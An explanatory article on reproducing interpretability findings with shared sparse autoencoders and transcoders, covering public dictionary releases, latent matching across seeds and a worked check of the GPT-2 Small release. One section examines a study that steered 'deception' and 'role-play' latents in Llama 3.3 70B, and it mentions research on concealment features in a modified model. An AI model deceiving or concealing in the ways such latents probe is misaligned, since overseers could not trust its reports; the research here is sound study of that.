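# Reproducing interpretability findings with shared pre-trained feature dictionaries

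## What is a feature dictionary, and what counts as reproducing a finding made with one?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Much of their work on language models relies on a feature dictionary, a second trained network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Training a good dictionary takes a lot of compute, so many researchers download one that another group has published. Their findings then depend on both the language model and the dictionary, and anyone who repeats the work has to decide which of them to keep.

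### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream:

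h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The numbers that the model computes at any of these points while it processes a text are its activations.

Collecting the texts that strongly activate a single neuron (a hidden unit of an MLP) often fails to show what the neuron represents, because a neuron tends to respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and stores them as nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations. If so, each concept is spread over many neurons that also help represent other concepts, and the interpretable units are directions rather than single neurons.

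Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise even where concepts do not outnumber neurons. Several results from 2026 also make neurons look easier to interpret than the standard account suggests. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) traces much of the measured overlap to shared word forms. Most of the neurons that fire for both a river bank and a bank that lends money respond to the word "bank", and only a few compress two concepts into one unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, offer a way to reconcile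 these results with the standard account. In the model they tested, a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a dictionary's units, while its weaker activations mixed concepts.

One advantage of neurons for reproducibility is that they come with the model, so two groups that study the same model study the same neurons. A dictionary has to be trained separately, and a different training run produces a different dictionary.

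### Sparse autoencoders

The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to reconstruct an activation vector from a few active parts. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which describes a public set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

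Here x is an activation vector with n entries, x̂ is its reconstruction, and f(x) has M entries, with M much larger than n. Lieberum and colleagues used values of M from about 16,000 to about a million. Each entry of f(x) belongs to one numbered unit, a latent. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of latent i. Its dot product with x, plus a bias, determines how strongly the latent activates. Column i of W_dec is the decoder vector d_i, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Written out, the second equation is

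x̂ = b_dec + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_M(x) d_M

and on any given token nearly all of the terms are zero.

A feature is the pattern or concept that a latent is taken to represent. Many papers use "feature" for both the concept and the latent, which causes little confusion when there is only one dictionary, but the distinction matters when there are two. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, speak of shared features but call "shared latents" a misnomer, since a latent is a row and a column of one particular dictionary.

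Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over activations from billions of tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises latent activity. Without some pressure towards sparsity, the problem would have too many solutions, because M directions in a space of only n dimensions can combine to give the same x in infinitely many ways.

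The natural penalty is L0, the number of non-zero entries in f(x), but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent cannot learn from it. Early SAEs therefore used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations, and let σ be a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. An SAE can reduce this penalty without making the activations sparser, by making every activation tiny and every decoder vector long. Holding each decoder vector to length one during training prevents this.

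TopK SAEs keep the K largest entries and set the others to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty, and every token has the same limit on active latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and values below it become zero, so the number of active latents can differ between tokens. Their training penalises L0, the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient because L0 has no usable one.

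Suppose, for example, that four latents have the values 1.4, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.3 before σ is applied. A ReLU keeps the first three, and the L1 penalty is 2.5λ. TopK with K = 1 keeps only the 1.4. JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.5 keeps 1.4 and 0.9 unchanged, and the L0 penalty is 2λ.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model. It does not describe how the model computed it. For that purpose Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the transcoder, which has the same architecture as an SAE and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict that MLP's output:

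L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

A transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for the MLP. With one transcoder per layer, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one at the same token position is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the dot product is computed from the weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues also rated latents for interpretability without knowing whether each came from a transcoder or an SAE. They judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents. The sample was small, but it gave no sign that transcoder latents are harder to interpret.

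In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that introduced this method of analysis, reconstruct the MLP output at layer ℓ as

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

where a^k holds the activations of the latents at layer k. The gain is shorter explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed them into latents at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues name the price as well. With the per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced one another from layer to layer, and if the model really works that way, the CLT hides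 it. So two dictionaries can give different accounts of the same model on the same prompt.

Substituting the CLT's reconstructions for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. This is too inaccurate to explain any single answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local version for each prompt they study. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run, and add error terms to correct for whatever the CLT missed. On that prompt, the local version matches the original's activations exactly, and the direct effects of latents on one another become linear.

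An attribution graph is a diagram of those effects. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w_(s→t) sums all the linear routes from its decoder vectors to the encoder vector of t. The edges into a latent add up to its value before the activation function. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers prune them to the most influential part.

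The error terms guarantee an exact match however poor the dictionary is. The replacement score measures how much of the influence in a graph runs through latents rather than error terms. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

To make a graph readable, researchers give each latent a label, a short description usually written by a language model from texts that activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose had a Llama model write each label from 40 text samples, then scored the label by whether the model could use it to tell activating texts from others. To test what a latent does, researchers can ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero, and measure the change in the output. They can also steer the model towards the feature by raising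 the latent's activation or adding its decoder vector to the model's activations. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found that ablating either the "Michael Jordan" latents or the "sport" latents had a large effect on the model's score for "basketball".

### Why a latent's number means nothing outside its dictionary

The numbering of latents is arbitrary. Take any reordering of the M latents, written as a permutation matrix P. Replace W_enc with P W_enc, b_enc with P b_enc, and W_dec with W_dec Pᵀ, and move any thresholds along with their latents. The activations become P f(x), and the reconstruction is

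W_dec Pᵀ P f(x) + b_dec = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

which is exactly what it was before. The loss is the same too, so training has no reason to prefer one order over another. In two dictionaries trained from different seeds (the numbers that fix the random starting weights), latent 4,512 of the first has no relation to latent 4,512 of the second.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same MLP of a small model, Pythia 160M. Latent 1,817 of one and latent 66 of the other both respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often". Their vectors point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

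Every comparison across dictionaries therefore has to look for each latent's counterpart by comparing vectors. A procedure that pairs off all the latents will also pair those with no real counterpart. In the same experiment, a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations was paired with one for characters embedded in longer words, at a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose therefore count a feature as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors pair the same two latents, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. This cut-off is a convention, and the reported number of shared features will depend on the rule a study uses.

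Even within one public release, a layer and a latent number may not identify a latent. Lieberum and colleagues published several SAEs of differing sparsity for each point they covered in the model, so identifying one of their latents also requires naming the exact SAE.

Matching features across dictionaries removes the differences that come from numbering. Any features left unmatched are substantive differences, and they affect what a finding can claim. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, and argue that the choice of measuring tool is part of the evidence for any interpretation that relies on it.

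### Re-run, retraining and independent replication

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question with their own data. These definitions are hard to apply to a dictionary because it is learned from data but researchers use it as an instrument. It helps to separate three kinds of repetition by what happens to the dictionary.

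| Repetition | Model | Prompts | Dictionary | Code | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Same | Same | Same | Same, or rewritten to do the same | Coding mistakes, missing settings, misreported numbers |
| Retraining | Same | Same | Same recipe, new seed | Same | Findings that depend on one training run |
| Independent replication | Same or different | Same or new | Another group's or another recipe | Often new | Findings that depend on the recipe, the training text or the original model |

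A re-run should agree almost to the last digit. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) checked a new implementation of CLTs against the reference software before using it. All 90 of the top-ranked latents agreed, with errors of about one part in a million. A check like this rules out a coding mistake, but it cannot show whether any other dictionary would contain the same latents. Two teams that download the same dictionary share any quirks it has, so their agreement about a latent is weaker evidence than it looks, even if they wrote their code separately.

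Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the seed, so any disagreement between the SAEs must come from the starting weights. The meaning of that disagreement is less clear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes two possible explanations for a latent that has no counterpart in the new dictionary. The new dictionary may lack the direction that the latent represents, or it may cover the same region of activation space with different latents.

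An independent replication is the most persuasive of the three when it succeeds and the hardest to interpret when it fails. Jacopin's main experiment tested a claim by Anthropic researchers that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. Jacopin split the claim into three parts: that steering works at only one position in the prompt, that this position is the line break before the rhyming line, and that latents for the planned word are already active there. The first part held in all seven combinations of open models and CLTs, but the effective position was at or next to the end of the prompt, where the rhyme word was due. Jacopin did not recover the other two parts. Because the model, the dictionary, the prompts and the method of finding latents all differed from the original, the failure cannot be attributed to any one of them, and Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition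 rather than a refutation. The National Academies' report treats replication as a matter of degree, so a result like this does not have to be classed as a simple pass or fail.

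## What does a shared dictionary make it possible to check?

Outsiders can re-run an experiment only if the weights of the original dictionary and the model are public. Some of the best-known early SAEs were trained on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, whose weights are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments that used them. With an open release, anyone can download both the model and the dictionary.

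### The public releases

Google has published two large sets of dictionaries, one for the Gemma 2 models (Lieberum and colleagues) and one for Gemma 3 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of a Llama model, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team at Alibaba, 2026) does the same for seven of the team's own models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released two SAEs in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*).

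| Release | Models | Layers and sites | Latents per dictionary | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; a few SAEs for the 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B | Every layer of 2B and 9B: attention output, MLP output, residual stream. Transcoders for 2B | 16K to 1M | Google's private pre-training text |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 layers: the same three sites, plus transcoders | 32K and 128K | SlimPajama (public) |
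| Goodfire's Llama SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | Residual stream at one layer each (19 and 50) | 65K for the 70B model | LMSYS-Chat-1M (public chat logs) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruction-tuned | Every layer: the same three sites, plus transcoders. CLTs for 270M and 1B | 16K to 1M | Google's private pre-training text; chats for the instruction-tuned models |
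| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Every layer, residual stream only | 32K to 128K | Alibaba's private pre-training text |

Both Google sets carry the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows any reuse that gives credit, although the Gemma 2 models have a more specific licence. Goodfire's weights fall under Meta's community licences for Llama, and Qwen uses its own licence.

Researchers who want attribution graphs need a transcoder for every layer, which narrows the choice to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 3 models. Fewer models have cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT has a decoder for every pair of layers, so its size grows with the square of the model's depth, and McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for their two smallest models. Their transcoders and CLTs come in two versions, with and without an extra linear path from input to output, so anyone who cites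 a latent from this set has to say which version it belongs to.

Outsiders need only a dictionary's weights to re-run an experiment, but they can't repeat the dictionary's training exactly if the training text is private. This was one motive for *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which adds SAEs trained on the public FineWeb-Edu text for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. McDougall and colleagues offer another partial remedy. They published dictionaries from several seeds at a few layers of each model, for one combination of width and sparsity, so users can compare training runs without doing any training.

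### From a latent's address to a repeated experiment

A release gives each latent a fixed address. One example is latent 6,180 in the 32K Llama Scope SAE for the residual stream at layer 17. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, labels it "concepts related to self-awareness and consciousness". Given this address, a stranger can check a claim about the latent in four steps:

1. Download Llama 3.1 8B and the SAE file for that layer and width.
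2. Run any text through the model, take the activation vector x at layer 17, and compute f_6180(x) for each token.
3. Compare the texts that activate the latent most strongly with its label, and try texts that the original researchers did not use.
4. Repeat the intervention. For steering, this means replacing the residual stream h with h + α d_6180 while the model writes, where d_6180 is the latent's decoder vector and α sets the strength.

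Without the shared file, the stranger would first have to train a dictionary and then look for a counterpart to the latent, and there might not be one.

SAELens, an open-source Python library, handles much of the first two steps. It downloads a published SAE by release name and applies it at the right point in the model. Neuronpedia lets people do much of the third step in a browser, where a reader who doubts a label can see the evidence behind it. For example, its page for latent 65,279 of Goodfire's 70B SAE shows the label "running large models", the name of the Gemini model that wrote it, and the tokens that the latent promotes most (" models" and " model"). The page also shows that the activation data came from 10,000 chat prompts of 128 tokens each.

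These checks require a latent's complete address, including its layer. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team stopped a model from slipping into Chinese in an English answer by suppressing latent 6,159, and made a model continue a story in classical Chinese by activating latent 36,398. The caption and text identify the models as Qwen3 but do not name the layer in either example. Of the SAEs released for Qwen3 models, 120 are wide enough to contain a latent 36,398, with 72 for the 8B model (36 layers at two levels of sparsity) and 48 for the 30B model. A reader could test all 120 to find which one responds to classical Chinese, but identifying the exact SAE in the caption would have made that search unnecessary.

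Users also have to prepare activations in the way each dictionary requires. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), outside researchers tested 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. They could apply the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope weights directly, but for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs they first had to centre and normalise each vector and subtract the decoder bias. Their measurements were close to the published ones where the two can be compared. Two Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B are labelled as having 36 and 70 active latents per token, and the researchers measured 38.3 and 76.1. Outside researchers cannot exactly reproduce the filter used to train Qwen-Scope, because the Qwen Team excluded unusually large activations without specifying the cut-off.

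### What readers found in the GPT-2 Small release

Joseph Bloom did this kind of checking in early 2024 for *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a release of 12 SAEs with about 25,000 latents each and the training code that later grew into SAELens. To measure each SAE's quality, Bloom replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and recorded the next-token prediction loss. The loss rose from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

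Overnight, a reader found an error in the training code. Bloom had used ghost gradients, a method for reviving latents that never activate (dead latents). The method gives a dead latent the substitute activation exp(z), where z is the latent's value before the ReLU. This substitute stays positive and changes with z. Bloom's code computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead. A dead latent has a negative z, so the result was always exp(0) = 1, and training had no signal for correcting the latent's encoder vector. Bloom ran new experiments and found that the SAEs were still good. Bloom had credited ghost gradients for the low number of dead latents in the later layers, but it came from using a smaller dictionary.

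A second reader then evaluated the weights for layers 1 and 7 with different code. The number of active latents per token matched Bloom's figures, but the prediction loss was 6.45 at layer 1 and 4.38 at layer 7, where Bloom had reported 3.33 and 3.45. The layer 1 result would mean that the reconstruction severely degraded the model's predictions. The reader thought the error was equally likely to be in their own code or in Bloom's.

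Bloom first suspected that the reader had taken activations from the wrong point. These SAEs read the residual stream before each layer, whereas Gemma Scope's read it after, so "layer 7" refers to different places in the two releases. The reader had already ruled this out. Bloom then loaded one of the reader's SAEs, got poor results from it too, and concluded that the two codebases treated the decoder bias differently. The reader pointed to the line of code that handled the bias the same way Bloom's did. Bloom tried the proposed correction on the reader's other SAEs, found that it helped with only some of them, and withdrew the explanation.

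Logan Riggs, another researcher, found the cause. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on texts of 128 tokens, while the second reader's code used texts of any length. Beyond 128 tokens, the reconstructions became much worse. When the reader cut the texts to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's. The discrepancy came from a limit on where the SAEs work, and neither side had a bug that mattered to the result. The reader warned that anyone who used the SAEs on ordinary longer inputs would run into this limit. Commenters suspected that the way GPT-2 encodes token positions was responsible, because the reader's SAEs for a Pythia model, also trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, had no such problem. They did not test that explanation in the thread.

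The same discussion led to one of Neuronpedia's first SAE collections. The site's developer uploaded thousands of Bloom's latents, each with its own address, and invited readers to propose and score labels.

### Steering deception latents in Llama 3.3 70B

Recent studies often depend on far more elaborate claims about latents. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) is a good test of how much a shared dictionary helps. The researchers, from the company AE Studio, found that language models often claim to have experiences when prompted to focus on their own focusing. They wanted to know whether such claims are role-play. If so, strengthening latents for deception and role-play should make the claims more common.

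Berg and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the self-focus prompt and asked whether it was conscious. In each trial, they used Goodfire's online interface to suppress or amplify two to four randomly chosen SAE latents related to deception and role-play. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with suppression and 16% of 50 with amplification. If these claims were role-play, suppression should have made them less common. The model also answered more truthfully under suppression, averaging 0.44 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 0.20 under amplification. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model's denials may be the role-play, but stress that none of this shows that it is conscious.

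Some checks need only the published numbers. The two percentages correspond to 48 and 8 trials, and a standard comparison of two proportions gives z = 8.06, which matches the value Berg and colleagues report. They report the same value for a separate experiment in which they steered six latents one at a time, so one of the two is probably a copying error. They also say that the model claimed consciousness at close to the maximum rate when any of the six was suppressed. The data they posted online are more mixed. At the strongest suppression, the model claimed consciousness in 6 to 10 of 10 runs, depending on the latent, compared with 3 of 10 without steering. The two weakest effects came from latents labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "Acts of deception and dishonesty", while two latents with role-play labels reached 10 out of 10. Ten runs per latent are too few to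 conclude much from this difference, but it leaves open how much the effect has to do with deception, if anything.

Going further requires a re-run, and some of the ingredients are missing.

| Ingredient | What is public |
|---|---|
| Weights | The model and the SAE, both downloadable |
| Layer | 50, the only layer of the 70B model for which Goodfire released an SAE |
| Latent numbers | None; only the six labels |
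| Steering strength | −0.6 to +0.6, in the units of Goodfire's interface |
| Prompts | The full wording, including the instructions for scoring answers |

Goodfire retired the interface in February 2026, according to a note it added to its earlier post *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, so nobody can now repeat the experiment by the original route. But Goodfire still listed the weights of the 70B SAE on the model-hosting site Hugging Face in June 2026, and Neuronpedia's *50-RESID-POST-GF* page linked to the same file in July. The card for the smaller SAE, Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, was still online in August. When Goodfire released these SAEs, it said they powered its interface, so the downloadable file should contain the latents that Berg and colleagues steered. Running the experiment locally takes about 140 GB of memory for the model at 16 bits per weight, plus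 4.3 GB for the SAE.

The missing latent numbers are the bigger obstacle. The labels came from Goodfire's interface, and a different model wrote Neuronpedia's labels for the same SAE, so a search for "Acts of deception and dishonesty" may return several latents or none with that wording. Anyone re-running the experiment would have to choose among the candidates by reading the texts that activate them. Choosing the ones that reproduce the published effect would make the test circular. Berg and colleagues promised to release their code, which would show which latents they used if it includes the numbers. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a later study of a modified Llama 3.3 70B, does report its latents by number. One of them, 6,725, responds to stock phrases in which a model describes itself as an AI.

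The steering strength is easier to recover. Neither Berg and colleagues nor Goodfire gives the factor that converts a setting of 0.6 into a value of α, the multiple of the decoder vector added at layer 50. But Goodfire published a demonstration in which it steered the same model to talk like a pirate about the Andromeda galaxy. Traces of pirate speech appeared at 0.4, the style changed completely at about 0.5, and by 1.4 every factual claim was wrong. Repeating that demonstration with the open weights would give a rough conversion. One could also sweep α over a wide range and compare the shape of the whole curve with the published one.

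No one seems to have published a replication of the steering experiment. With the open weights, researchers can approximate it closely, but they can't re-run it exactly until the latent numbers and the conversion factor are available.

### What a re-run cannot detect

If someone obtained the missing details and got 96% and 16% again, that would rule out a mistake in the code. It would not show that the latents represent deception, because any quirk of the dictionary would affect both experiments.

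Imagine that the decoder vector of a "deception" latent is really a mixture, d = a + u, where a is a direction for deception and u is an unrelated direction that makes the model more likely to deny being conscious. Training might produce such a mixture if the two often occurred together in the chat logs. Steering then changes the residual stream to

h + αd = h + αa + αu

and the contribution of u is present in every re-run, however many groups carry one out. The activating texts might all be about deception, so the label would look right too. Separating a from u takes a second dictionary in which they fall into different latents, or an experiment that does not rely on a dictionary.

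Researchers can find some faults in a dictionary by changing its inputs, as a reader did by feeding Bloom's SAEs texts longer than 128 tokens. They can find other faults only by comparing dictionaries. In the discussion of the GPT-2 release, Bloom called for interpretability researchers to train many SAEs on the same model and check whether the results agreed. Bloom, who used to work in computational biology, compared this to DNA sequencing, where biologists routinely run their methods many times.

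## Would a second training run find the same features?

A second training run would find only some of the same features. Researchers who retrained a dictionary with a new seed have recovered anywhere from under 2% to over 90% of its features. These studies used different dictionaries and different rules for deciding that two latents match, and the rules account for part of the range.

### Matching latents, with an example

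Take two dictionaries, A and B, from separate training runs, with three latents each. These are the cosine similarities between their decoder vectors:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching matches each latent in A to the most similar latent in B. Both A1 and A2 match to B1, and A3 matches to B3, so B2 has no match.

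The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, uses each latent exactly once and finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05, the highest of the six possible pairings. A1 and B1 have a similarity of 0.95, but pairing them would leave A2 with no better match than B2, so the total would be at most 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.65. Two of the three chosen pairs pass a cut-off of 0.7. The third, A3 with B3, has a similarity of only 0.40 and is paired because those two latents are left over.

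Nearest-neighbour matching also puts two of the three latents above the cut-off, and the two methods usually agree on real dictionaries too. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same proportion of shared features with both. They preferred the Hungarian algorithm because nearest-neighbour matching can assign many latents to the same partner, but the Hungarian algorithm takes a lot of time and memory. In an early blog post about the experiment, EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, said that matching two dictionaries of 131,000 latents takes eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory. The time grows with the cube of the number of latents, so doubling that number would multiply the time by eight.

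### Nine dictionaries from one recipe

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens of the model's own training text and changing only the seed. By their strict rule, with its cut-off of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder vectors, two runs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3.1 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. (The blog post had given 53% for the Pythia experiment. The paper does not explain the change.)

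The similarities formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs, which makes the cut-off less arbitrary. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excludes more than 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven further SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total, and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of latents still appeared in only one of the nine. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would miss all eight times, since 0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013. Latents must therefore differ greatly in stability, with some reappearing in almost every run and others in almost none. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes the same split into two groups. The best-fitting curve for Paulo and Belrose's data also levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would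 stay unmatched however many runs were added.

How often a latent fires partly predicts whether it has counterparts in other SAEs. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often had none. Between these extremes, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents with eight counterparts.

Some unmatched latents are still meaningful. When Paulo and Belrose tested the labels of two SAEs, the average score was 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. Features that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but a sizeable fraction of the latents found in only one run also scored highly. One latent responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal prose, and its label scored 0.91. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.27 and a vague label about punctuation and short connecting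 words, which scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

A latent in a shared dictionary may have a convincing label and still be specific to the training run that produced the dictionary. If the dictionary has no latent for some concept, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because another run of the same recipe might produce one.

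### Width, sparsity and training length

Paulo and Belrose also changed the settings of their Pythia SAEs one at a time. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were wider or had more active latents per token (a larger k). Longer training increased the overlap. The layer mattered less. Overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that k can have a large effect on feature stability. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable at k = 64, about 56% at k = 128, and almost none at k = 256. Stability rose along an S-shaped curve during training at the two smaller values but stayed near zero at k = 256, so longer training does not make features stable in every setup, at least within a billion tokens.

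In the same work, six statistics computed from one dictionary predicted which of its features were stable. This is useful for people who have a downloaded dictionary but no second run to compare it with. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the predictor ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. A predictor fitted to one seed's dictionary worked almost as well on another seed's dictionary as a predictor fitted to that second dictionary.

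The effect of width suggests that very small dictionaries should be very stable, and Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used an SAE with only 15 latents to sort the steps in a model's written reasoning into categories such as applying a known formula. They averaged the activations over each sentence and allowed three latents to be active at a time. To test the categories, they retrained the SAE from five seeds and compared all ten pairs of runs, using the Hungarian algorithm to match latents. On average, 93.3% of latents (14 out of 15) had a partner with a cosine above 0.7. The worst pair of runs matched 12 latents and the best pairs matched all 15. The average cosine was 0.886.

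That is reassuring for their categories, but the cut-off may be easier to pass in their setting. In an appendix, Venhoff and colleagues mention that decoder vectors within their dictionaries tended to have cosines near 1 with one another. If all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, even a wrong pairing passes 0.7. A few matches failed, so this SAE was not that extreme, but the match rate for deliberately wrong pairings would show how much of the 93.3% to expect from the vectors' general similarity alone.

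In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK SAEs of various widths on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. At each width, they counted the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs of decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Latents | k | Share matched across seeds | Approximate number matched |
|---|---|---|---|
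| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 3,560 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 17,860 |

The doubling of k between the second and third rows may explain some of the last drop. The share of features that reappear falls as the dictionary grows, but their number, calculated from the other figures and shown in the final column, keeps rising. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale. Peng and colleagues think instead that wider dictionaries recover a growing set of common features along with many rarer ones. In support, they found that 72.6% of the decoder vectors in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every wider one they trained, up to 131,072 latents. They also found that dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their decoder vectors. These results come from embeddings of whole texts, and Peng and colleagues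 leave the test on a language model's residual stream to future work.

Small size does not guarantee stability. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on a tiny model that writes children's stories (*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, 2026). Only about 30% of the latents had a match of 0.7 or better, the same share as for Llama's 131,000 latents. The small SAEs kept 16 of their 64 latents active on every token, so they were not very sparse.

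### Is TopK the problem?

Earlier studies by Leask and colleagues and by Braun and colleagues had found much more overlap, with SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different seeds sharing more than 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs had fewer latents than theirs and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. To test the second difference, they trained several kinds of SAE on GPT-2. The ReLU SAEs overlapped more than the TopK ones. So did Gated SAEs, which use the same penalty but compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The high GPT-2 figures and the low Llama figure can therefore both be right. But most recent releases use TopK or JumpReLU, because these reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, so we can infer little about them from the older figures.

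Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached nearly the opposite view of TopK. They argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a standard measure of an SAE's quality, and that a good recipe can achieve it. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

PW-MCC = (1/M) × the sum of |cos(d_i, d′_i)| over all M latents

Here d′_i is the decoder vector that the Hungarian algorithm assigns to d_i. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions, ignoring order and sign. The score has no cut-off, so a pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the sum, whereas Paulo and Belrose would count it as a miss.

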